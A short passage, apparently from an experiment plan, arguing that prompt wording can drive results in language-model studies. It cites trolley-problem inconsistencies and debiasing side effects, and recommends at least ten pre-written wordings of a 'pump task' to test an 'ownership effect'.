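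Finally, the wording of the prompt may matter more than the factors under study. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave models the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save several, and an equivalent story set in the sky. Most models answered the two versions inconsistently. Many also called diverting the trolley permissible but didn't divert it, or called it impermissible and diverted it anyway. Instructions meant to reduce bias can also have unpredictable effects. In *CogBias*, they greatly reduced the preference for the first option but made judgements of probability and risk slightly worse.

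The pump task should therefore have at least ten wordings, written before the first run and used equally in every arm. If the ownership effect appears in only two of them, those wordings probably caused it. An analysis that pooled all the runs could miss this, however many runs it included.
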